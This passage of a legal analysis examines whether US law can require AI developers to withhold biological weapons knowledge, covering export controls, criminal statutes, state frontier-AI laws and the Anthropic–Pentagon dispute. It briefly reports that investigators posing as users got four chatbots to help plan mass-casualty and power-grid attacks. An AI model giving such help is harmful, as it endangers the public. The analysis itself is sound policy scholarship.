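*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that after the settlement, New Jersey ordered the company to stop and then passed its own law. The law makes it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed gun manufacturer. Although the law is not an export rule, the company's challenge to it has produced the most recent appeals ruling on code as speech.

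On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled against Defense Distributed. It held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of it communicates ideas. It rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task without expressing anything. The court reasoned that if all code were speech, even laws against distributing ransomware would be constitutionally suspect. It said judges should therefore look at the type of code, who is using it, who or what receives it, and why.

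The company's complaint failed because it did not explain what its various files contained or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those facts. The court did not hold that gun files are unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code.

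Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. They do disagree, because the Ohio professor did not have to prove that anyone used his source code expressively. According to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the petition is still pending.

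### Could the government license model weights?

These cases suggest that the government could defend requiring a licence to export model weights more easily than requiring one to export a virology paper. No one can read weights as an explanation of anything. A company that copies them to a data centre abroad is moving a working product, which looks functional under the Third Circuit's approach. A researcher who posts weights so that other scientists can study how the model works has a better claim to be communicating with people, but a court might still apply only intermediate scrutiny, as in Junger's case.

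The comparison with code weakens once the government explains why it requires a licence. A decryption program unlocks a disc and a gun file runs a printer, but a language model produces text for someone to read. If officials restrict a model because it produces good explanations of virology, they are restricting it for what readers might learn, which makes the rule look content-based. The government would have a stronger case for restricting a biological design tool that sends sequences directly to a DNA synthesis machine, because such a tool is more like a printable gun file than a textbook.

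### The current rules on weights and biology software

For a time, the United States had a licensing rule for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Models with openly available weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Because the threshold measured computing power rather than knowledge, a small model trained to design viruses would have fallen below it.

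Companies were supposed to start complying with the framework on May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement left the status of the control on model weights unclear, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted at the time. On November 19, 2026, a new rule deleted the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The rule mainly concerns who may use advanced chips, including through data centres abroad.

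Export controls on biological design software are narrower. Since 2021 the American export control list has covered software made for certain DNA synthesis machines if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. That entry does not cover an AI model that suggests new proteins but is not made for such a machine.

Unlisted models can still need a licence. The export rules forbid sending an item abroad without a licence if the sender knows that the recipient will use it to develop or make biological weapons. This applies to private weights and unpublished software even though they aren't on any list. The department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it probably did with Anthropic in June 2026. Weights that a developer has already published are much harder to restrict, because the exemption for published material covers software as well as written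 information.

### Answers to users inside the United States

Export rules do not give the government a general power to stop an American model from answering an American user. If a citizen in Ohio asks a model running in Virginia about a listed virus, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything. The same is true if the user has a green card.

The legal position changes if the user in Ohio is a foreign student. Most answers about biology would still be exempt because they repeat published information. But if the model gave the student unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen, the developer might have made a deemed export by releasing controlled technology. Giving the same answer to the student's American roommate would not be an export.

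Merely letting foreigners use a model is less clearly an export. A user of a hosted model receives answers, not the weights, much like the foreign researcher who operates a controlled instrument without learning how to build it. The government did not explain how its June order addressed this problem.

That order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A developer that could might have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans, since the law behind it does not let officials restrict what Americans may learn.

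## Criminal law on teaching people to make biological weapons

Criminal law sometimes bars one American from telling another how to make a biological weapon, while export rules do not. The federal law closest to a ban on sharing weapons know-how is section 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1999. Under this section, whether sharing instructions is a crime depends on what the person sharing them intends or knows, so one person can legally share a page that another would commit a crime by sharing. The section does not make any information secret.

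### The two offences

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes two offences. Both cover teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject by any means. The first applies to people who intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, and the second to people who give it to someone they know intends to use it that way. Either offence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation.

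Section 842(p) applies to biological weapons because its definition of weapons of mass destruction includes any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin. A biological agent is any microorganism or infectious substance that can cause death or disease in people, animals or plants. This definition is much broader than the list of pathogens that laboratories must register to possess.

Suppose a microbiologist explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium to a friend who has announced a plan to infect a crowd. The microbiologist commits the knowledge offence, even while hoping the friend will give up the plan. Someone who posts the same instructions online so that a stranger will carry out an attack commits the intent offence, even without knowing who will read them. Neither offence requires an attack, and it is no defence that the instructions were already in a library.

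### Why Congress required intent or knowledge

In April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, and within hours someone had posted instructions for building a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing such information. The Senate approved it, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study of whether a ban would be constitutional.

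The US Department of Justice (1997) delivered that study two years later. It found that anyone could easily get bomb-making instructions, and that the Library of Congress alone held at least 50 publications largely devoted to them. It concluded that Congress could not ban such publications outright, but could punish people who shared the information to help someone commit a crime, or who shared it knowing that a recipient planned one.

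The department first considered the Supreme Court's rule on incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A weapons manual would almost never meet this test, because a reader might act on it months later or never. But the test protects people who argue that breaking the law is justified, and the department thought it had little relevance to teaching someone how to do so.

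Helping a criminal is a crime even if the help consists only of words. In the department's example, an architecture professor may show students the blueprint of a bank, but becomes an accomplice by giving it to robbers to help them rob it. It doesn't matter that the blueprint came from a textbook. The crime also doesn't have to be imminent. A person who teaches someone in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April can still be guilty of aiding the fraud.

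General publication is different because almost any useful fact will reach some reader who misuses it. If foreseeable misuse were enough for a conviction, encyclopedia publishers and explosives manufacturers would be at risk, and publishers could be safe only by publishing nothing. The department therefore proposed limiting the knowledge offence to cases where the defendant knows that a particular recipient intends to misuse the information, and Congress adopted this approach. A bookseller must refuse to sell a book on explosives to a customer who says he is planning a bombing, but can still sell it to others.

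### The murder manual

While the department was writing its report, a court was considering whether Paladin Enterprises could be liable for publishing *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry had followed advice in the book when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired him. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders.

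For the purposes of its request to end the case early, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murder, but argued that the First Amendment still protected it. The trial judge accepted this argument, but in 1997 a federal appeals court reversed the decision and allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, excerpted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), the appeals court treated detailed instructions as assistance, not advocacy. It held that a large audience does not by itself protect a speaker whose purpose is to help someone commit a crime. But the judges said that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. They expected the ruling to put few other publishers at risk. A film-maker whose work inspires a copycat crime, for example, did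 not intend to help anyone commit it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place. *Rice* supports the intent offence, but few defendants will concede their intent as Paladin did, so prosecutors would usually have to prove it from evidence such as advertising aimed at criminals.

### How prosecutors have used the law

The better-known cases under section 842(p) have involved bombs and firebombs, not biology. Eugene Volokh (2005) notes in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* that a website operator pleaded guilty to the intent offence in 2002. In 2020 a federal court sentenced an American soldier to 30 months in prison for distributing bomb-making information online, some of it to an undercover agent.

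The prosecution most like a chatbot case is that of Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had been to prison for arson. At a talk he gave in San Diego in 2003, a listener asked how he had built his firebomb, and he explained. Prosecutors later charged him with the intent offence. The judge refused to dismiss the charge on First Amendment grounds, but the jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coronado then pleaded guilty. The jurors' difficulty is understandable, because they had to decide whether he wanted his listeners to commit arson or was just answering a question about his past.

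Appeals courts have had little opportunity to rule on whether section 842(p) is constitutional because of guilty pleas. Convictions under it also seem rare. TRAC, a research organisation that tracks federal prosecutions, counts 12 convictions in fiscal 2026 for all of section 842, which also covers offences such as dealing in explosives without a licence.

### Biological weapons and material support

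Section 175, the main biological weapons statute, makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum penalty is life in prison. In 1995 courts convicted four members of a Minnesota anti-tax group under this law for possessing ricin, a poison they had discussed using against federal agents and local sheriffs. According to the US Department of Justice, they had learned to make it from a mail-order pamphlet. Section 175 would not have covered the pamphlet's publisher unless the publisher had joined or knowingly helped the members' plan.

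The statute also punishes anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to obtain a biological weapon. Technical advice could count as help, so a virologist who advises a terrorist group on its weapons programme could be guilty without touching a pathogen. Publishing a paper that the group later reads does not count as knowingly helping it.

Two further laws forbid giving terrorists "material support", which can include training and expert advice. One applies when a person knows or intends that the support will be used for any of a list of terrorist crimes, including violations of section 175. The other forbids knowingly supporting groups that the State Department has designated as foreign terrorist organisations. In 2019 Waheba Dais, a Wisconsin woman, pleaded guilty to attempting to support the Islamic State. She had shared instructions for making explosives and ricin through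 hacked social media accounts.

These laws do not cover general publication either. Supporting a designated group is a crime only if the support is given to the group or coordinated with it, a limit the Supreme Court relied on in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). For the listed crimes, the Department of Justice thought prosecutors would normally have to show that the publisher was practically certain the crime would follow. It also doubted that a manual sold to the public counted as material support.

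### Where Volokh would draw the line

Volokh, a law professor, uses the term "crime-facilitating speech" for information that helps some listeners commit crimes, whatever the speaker intends. Examples include a chemistry textbook and a newspaper report that names a witness. Volokh would let the government restrict such speech in three situations.

Volokh is most confident that the law may restrict speech to a few people when the speaker knows they are likely to use it for a crime. Suppose a retired burglar tells a friend how to disable an alarm while urging the friend not to break in. The advice helps the friend as much as if the burglar wanted the crime to happen, and it has almost no other value. Volokh would therefore treat a speaker who knows the speech will likely help a crime the same as one who intends it to. More tentatively, Volokh would allow restrictions on published facts with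 virtually no lawful use, such as other people's computer passwords.

The last exception is for speech that could help someone cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people. Volokh would tentatively let the government forbid publication even by private researchers who have never worked for it. People might then need government permission to do research in the most dangerous fields. This would be close to a born-secret rule for part of biology, and much broader than section 842(p).

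Volokh accepts that such a rule would suppress valuable work and might spread to less dangerous subjects. Volokh also doesn't want courts to estimate the probability of an attack, because it is too hard to judge. Like the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*, the exception would therefore not depend on probability, and it could cover almost any paper on a contagious virus. The exception would need a further test of how much a publication adds to what an attacker could already find. Volokh discusses such a test for crime-facilitating speech in general and concedes that the line would be hard to draw.

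In a later blog post, *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, Volokh considers the knowledge offence constitutional but not the intent offence, though he calls the arguments on the other side plausible. A jury has to guess at a publisher's purpose, and may guess wrong about someone with unpopular views. An intent requirement also does little to keep information from criminals. After the lawsuit against Paladin, opponents of censorship posted *Hit Man* online, and they could truthfully say that they did not want anyone to commit murder.

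### When a chatbot answers an unknown user

Suppose an anonymous user asks a chatbot how to make a virus more dangerous, gives no reason and gets a useful answer. A prosecutor would first have to show that the answer concerned making or using a weapon, and not just biology. It would help the prosecution that a chatbot, unlike a publisher, answers one person at a time. But the prosecutor would have difficulty proving that anyone had the required intent or knowledge.

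Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that speech the Constitution does not protect when it comes from a human is also unprotected when it comes from an AI system, but adds that it may be unclear who the speaker is and who can be held liable. The obvious defendant is the developer, because section 842(p) covers companies, and courts generally attribute to a company what its employees know and intend in their work. But no employee intended this answer to help an attack, and probably none knew the conversation was taking place.

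A developer knows that some of its millions of users are probably dangerous, but the knowledge offence requires knowledge of a particular recipient's plan. The Supreme Court took a similar view in a 2023 ruling on a suit by victims of terrorism, who accused Twitter and other companies of aiding the Islamic State. The Court held that knowing the group used their services did not make the companies accomplices to a particular attack.

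The case would be harder if the user had told the chatbot about a planned attack. A human adviser who answered such a user would commit the knowledge offence, but no employee of the company read the user's messages. A prosecutor could argue that a company should not escape liability by replacing its staff with software. The company could reply that knowledge in criminal law means awareness, and that it had trained the model to refuse such requests. The company has the better argument under the present wording, because courts usually read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

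Publishing a model's weights fits the offence even less well, because the developer does not know who will download them or what each person plans to do.

### Can a warning from monitoring supply the knowledge?

Many developers scan conversations for signs of misuse, and a warning could give them knowledge of a user's intent that they would otherwise lack. A message describing a planned attack is evidence of that intent. An alert that a user has asked about virology reveals little about it, because most people who ask about virology are students, patients or scientists.

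The US Department of Justice thought a speaker's awareness of a "high probability" that the recipient had a criminal purpose would count as knowledge. By that standard, a company would be in serious legal danger if a safety employee read a credible threat and let the chatbot keep giving that user weapons advice. The threat would not make earlier answers criminal, because the company did not have that knowledge when the chatbot gave them.

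The case of an alert that nobody opens is less clear, but deliberate ignorance is a poor defence here too. In 2011 the Supreme Court held, in a patent case, that a defendant who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it can be treated as knowing it. A company that switched off its alerts to avoid knowing would risk being treated this way, while one with too few staff to read them all would have a better defence.

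Undercover tests do not create the same liability. In November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained such help from four leading chatbots. The companies could not have committed the knowledge offence, because the investigators had no real plan to attack anyone. The results could still be used later as evidence that a company knew its safeguards were failing.

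### The Florida investigation

An investigation in Florida raises the same question about a company's state of mind, though it concerns guns and state law. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Uthmeier said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied responsibility.

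The Florida Attorney General's Office relies on a state law that treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. Florida courts ordinarily require proof that the helper intended the crime to happen, which would be very hard to show for a company whose product answered a customer's questions. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes. Those records could show what the company knew about dangerous users, but that knowledge alone would not prove intent.

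In September Uthmeier proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, as Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal suggests that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law is enough.

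### A reason for caution, but no duty to withhold

Section 842(p) gives developers good reason to act on credible threats, for example by closing the user's account. It does not require them to monitor users, filter answers or remove anything from a model. A developer could comply with it while answering every virology question from users who reveal no violent plan. On December 3, 2026, state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against chatbots that encourage gun violence (Associated Press, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). Companies may decline such requests unless another law lets officials order the safeguards.

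A withholding mandate would apply to every user, because it would depend on the subject of the answer. It could stop a would-be attacker who is careful not to mention an attack, which section 842(p) cannot do. But it would also block the students and scientists whom Congress protected by requiring intent or knowledge.

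## What federal and state governments can order AI developers to do now

No American law in force in December 2026 orders AI developers to withhold biological knowledge. Congress has not agreed on a general AI law, so developers answer to state laws and to federal statutes written for other purposes, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explained in July. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these mainly require developers to publish and follow a safety plan. The president has broad powers over defence production, foreign transactions and government purchasing, but Congress did not design any of them to control what a company tells the public.

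### California and New York enforce the developer's own plan

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must post a report before releasing a new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk.

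The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people by giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces this risk, but it chooses the method. It could block virology questions, monitor its users, or conclude that its model is too weak to need either.

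SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone can already find in much the same form without an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a published virology paper therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, even if a reader uses the paper to cause harm. It might create one if it combines scattered findings into an explanation that was not already available.

SB 53 lets California enforce commitments that large AI developers make in their own frameworks. If a framework commits a developer to blocking questions about making viruses more contagious, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer can change that commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law did not require Anthropic to get California's permission before it narrowed its biology filter in August 2026.

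New York's RAISE Act will work similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and can write rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department probably could not use that power to create a list of prohibited biological information. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks because the health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators.

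Legislators in both states had first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling mass casualties. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the final version dropped it. Under either ban, a developer whose model could help make a biological weapon would have had to install effective safeguards or not release the model, though neither ban specified any information to withhold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said SB 53 took a "very light-touch approach" by comparison.

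Even these laws face federal opposition. On December 11, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the agencies would need a court or Congress to override it.

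### The Defense Production Act compels supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes its three main parts. Title I lets the president make companies fill certain orders first. Title III lets the president pay for extra production of essential goods. Title VII contains various other powers, including one to collect information from companies.

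Preventing a biological attack would probably count as national defence, which the Defense Production Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have also used the Act for less obvious purposes. President Biden invoked it to speed up baby formula production. In October 2026, the Trump administration turned to it to increase fuel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) calls it a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

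Title I lets the government order a company to provide something, so it is hard to use for a withholding mandate. Title I also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, and a government lawyer might argue that officials could therefore allocate a model's advanced biology skills to approved laboratories. However, the Act limits the use of this power over the civilian market to scarce materials that defence programmes cannot otherwise get. A model's answers are not scarce in this way, because answering a student's question about a virus does not stop the model from answering the army's.

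Title VII of the Defense Production Act is a better fit but gives the president less power. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training and safety tests, and set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Mehra argues that it was unlawful because the Act exists to secure supplies, and officials wanted the information to regulate AI. If a court disagreed with Mehra, a president could again require developers to report which models can help with pathogens, but could not use those reports to order a developer to block anything.

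Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. The leading developers could use such an agreement to adopt a common biology filter with less risk that a competitor would sue them for collusion. A developer that wanted to answer more questions could decline to join.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to loosen restrictions on its model Claude by obtaining it without contractual limits on military use. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished two possible demands. The government could insist on buying the existing model under different terms, or it could make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. He called retraining the more extreme possibility.

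An order to retrain a model to remove its knowledge of virology would face the same objection as an order to remove its restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a version of Claude without that knowledge would be a new product. Even if Anthropic had to make that version for the government, it could still sell the original to everyone else.

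### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

Mark and Scher suggest in passing that emergency powers may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The most likely source of such powers is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. A president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest.

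The president could use the Act against a named foreign customer. For example, if intelligence agencies learned that a terrorist group's front company was paying for an American model, the president could forbid the developer to serve that company. The Act does not cover an American company answering an American user, because no foreigner has an interest in the exchange.

Congress has also limited the president's power to restrict information. Since 1988 the Act has exempted most trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and in 1994 Congress extended the exemption to information in any format. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video service. The exemption seems to cover a chatbot's explanation of a virus as information in a new format. It does not protect information already under certain export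 controls, but those controls leave out most published science.

The emergency powers are more useful against foreign software. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the 1977 Act to ban sales of antivirus programs from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Officials could try the same against a foreign chatbot that gave dangerous biology answers, though its owner would cite the TikTok rulings. A ban would do little to stop Americans from using a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

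### The government as a customer

A federal agency can set terms for the AI systems it buys. It could require a developer to filter biology answers on government accounts or to report attempts to get around the filter. These terms would not affect the version the public uses. If the agency demanded the same filter on every version the company sells, it would be using a contract to control speech outside the government's own programme, which the Supreme Court rejected in the 2013 case about HIV funding.

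In practice, agencies have asked for fewer restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order arose from a much larger dispute, in which the Defense Department tried to use its buying power to change what Anthropic allowed.

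The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

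On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it if it refused. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

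Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also thought the two threats contradicted each other, since by using the Defense Production Act the government would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while by applying the label it treated the company as a danger. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

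On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result, voting two to one to uphold the department's decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers.

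The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", a term that poorly fits an American company the department was still trying to hire. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority's reading still seems too broad, because a supplier that openly states what its product may not do is not sabotaging anything. If the government dislikes the terms, it can go elsewhere. An article on Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, lists the ordinary ways to do so, such as ending a contract or declining to renew it.

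Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided against Anthropic.

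Supply-chain exclusion is a poor way to make a model withhold biological information, because it removes a product from government systems without changing the public version. A company might change the public version to win back government business, but the appeals court's reasoning gives it little incentive to add restrictions. If limits on use can make a model unreliable for the military, a strict biology filter could count against a developer that wants to sell to a defence laboratory working on vaccines.

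### Why officials cannot simply reinterpret an old law

An agency that wanted to restrict AI might try to use an older, broadly worded statute such as the Public Health Service Act, which lets federal health officials make rules to stop diseases from spreading between states. A lawyer could argue that this power covers rules to prevent a chatbot from helping someone release a virus.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2021. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the same statute to stop landlords from evicting tenants, on the theory that evicted people would move and spread the virus. The Court ended the ban. It noted that the statute gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination, and said that Congress would have to clearly grant an agency power over so much of the housing market. A rule about what AI models may explain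 is as unlike those examples as the eviction ban was.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court first used that name in a majority opinion in 2022, when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old provision of the Clean Air Act to push the country's power stations away from coal. An agency would almost certainly need the same clear permission to decide what the most widely used AI systems may say about biology.

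Courts may be more generous to a president who cites national security. Justice Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not belong in cases about security and foreign policy. But in February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three, with Kavanaugh dissenting, that the 1977 emergency powers Act did not let Trump impose tariffs. Three of the six justices relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. A president who used the same Act to censor chatbots would have to explain why its power to "regulate" imports includes censorship but not tariffs.

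A second ruling makes it harder for agencies to rely on ambiguous statutes. Since 1984, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still consider the agency's expertise.

Suppose the health department decided that a developer "possesses" a listed virus if its model can write out the virus's genetic sequence. The developer would then have to register under the select agent rules. Before 2024, the department could have defended this as a reasonable way to apply an old word to new technology. Now a judge would decide what "possess" means in a statute about pathogens and toxins, and the department would probably lose.

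Mark and Scher conclude that Congress must pass a new law before an agency can require approval for AI models. They are right about a general approval system, which would affect a whole industry and has no clear basis in existing law. Their argument is weaker for a narrow order under a statute that clearly applies, such as an export rule covering unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin. They also warn that agency procedures may be too slow for AI. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, so a list of dangerous model abilities could be out of date by the time it took effect.

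### Pressure without an order

Officials who lack the power to order something can still ask for it. Federal scientists could tell a developer that its filter misses certain questions about toxins and suggest a fix. The developer might agree because the advice is good or because it wants to keep a good relationship with the government.

The Supreme Court set a limit on such requests in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and will soon enforce the RAISE Act. After a mass shooting at a Florida school in 2018, she urged insurers to reconsider their ties with gun groups. According to the association, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring such groups. The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First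 Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the association for its views.

Courts look at an official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A letter from a government scientist with no regulatory role would normally pass this test. A demand from the Commerce Department to block more virology would be much less likely to pass if it came with a reminder that the department can reimpose export controls. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that its dispute with Anthropic was only about a contract.

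The limit is hard to enforce. A developer that gives in has little reason to sue, because it needs the government's goodwill. A virologist who loses access to answers could sue, but would have to prove that the government caused the loss. In another 2024 case, the Court dismissed a lawsuit by social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such material. AI developers also have their own reasons to filter answers about biology. Even a plaintiff with a good case may not win damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier rulings had not clearly established that her conduct was illegal.

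### Two companies keep a secret by choice

Developers sometimes withhold dangerous knowledge without an order. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the affected algorithms or describe the companies' methods. The companies had informed the US government before the announcement. No general law makes a private company's discoveries about cryptography secret.

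The two companies could act within days and needed no legal definition of dangerous mathematics. But their silence does not bind anyone else, and that both found weaknesses suggests a third developer could too. The announcement also alerted other researchers that there were weaknesses to find. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency went further, confirming that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. American nuclear officials avoid this kind of confirmation, though here it also gave computer system operators a reason to replace the old algorithms.

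Secrecy suits this case because it is needed only until they have done so. Both companies plan to finish their own move to newer standards in the first half of 2027. Secrecy about a biological finding may have no such end date, since developing a vaccine can take years and may fail.

### Bills that would create real power

Several proposals in Congress would let officials stop or limit an AI model. Some could let officials require a biology filter, but none would make biological information secret.

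The proposal most directly concerned with biology comes from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz has said the senators are working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. As of September 14, they had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

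A power to block releases could in practice force developers to withhold information. An official who thinks a model explains virology too well could block its release until the developer adds a filter. The developer would probably comply, because the model might no longer be competitive by the time a lawsuit ended. The bill would also override state AI laws, which could include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, depending on the final wording.

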